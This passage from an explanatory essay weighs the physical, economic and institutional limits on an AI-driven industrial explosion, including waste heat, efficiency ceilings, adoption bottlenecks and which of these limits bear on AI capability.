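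The first row probably understates the warming. That much heat equals the heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to cause about 3°C of warming, including feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than nuclear or fossil energy, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. The supply of sunlight and land matters more for solar panels than the heat they add.

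Greater efficiency would postpone these limits only briefly. If every device reached its theoretical maximum, the ninefold saving that Cullen and Allwood calculated would let the economy double about three more times without using more energy. That would take about 100 years at 2.3% growth, but only three years if the economy doubled every year.

Murphy also doubts that the economy could keep growing once its use of energy and materials stopped rising. Suppose that half of spending goes on physical goods when their output stops growing, and the rest of the economy keeps total output growing by 2.3% a year. Physical goods would then account for 5% of spending after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would become almost free, although nobody could live without them. Murphy considers this absurd, since one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. His argument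 resembles the one Aghion and colleagues make about cost disease.

Physics therefore rules out unlimited growth on Earth, but Murphy's formula implies that an automated economy could become about 100 times larger before its waste heat alone warmed the planet by 1°C. This limit would not prevent an industrial explosion from starting, though it would eventually end it.

### Institutions as the bottleneck

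Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They criticise the view, which they say many heads of AI companies hold, that superintelligence will transform society by removing every human and organisational obstacle.

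This argument applies regardless of how efficient machines are or how many are built. Even with an excellent AI system, a hospital introducing a new treatment still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade patients to accept the treatment. If these steps take most of the time, the bottleneck formula applies to them just as it does to construction.

Binder replies that institutions would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but would not stop it. People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. If one country banned autonomous factories, others could allow them and become much richer. However, rapid adoption of chatbots is weak evidence about factories, because using a chatbot requires no building permit or power line. Governments could also restrict exports of essential equipment, as several already do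 with chip-making machines, but they would have to maintain the restrictions for as long as the technology remained profitable.

### Which claims are about AI's ability?

Slower economic growth, waste heat and cautious institutions limit what people can do with an AI system's answers, but not which problems the system can solve. If an AI system designed an excellent power station that took ten years to build, the delay would reduce the system's effect on the economy without making the design any worse.

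Physical bottlenecks affect AI capability when AI developers need the scarce input themselves. For example, a company that can't get enough electricity or chips for a larger training run may end up with a less capable model. The claim that ideas become harder to find also concerns capability, because it applies to AI research as well as motor research.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because the failure of one part can be enough to destroy a whole system. In 1986 the failure of a single seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. An AI system that surpassed people only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if motors, power stations and factories never improved again.
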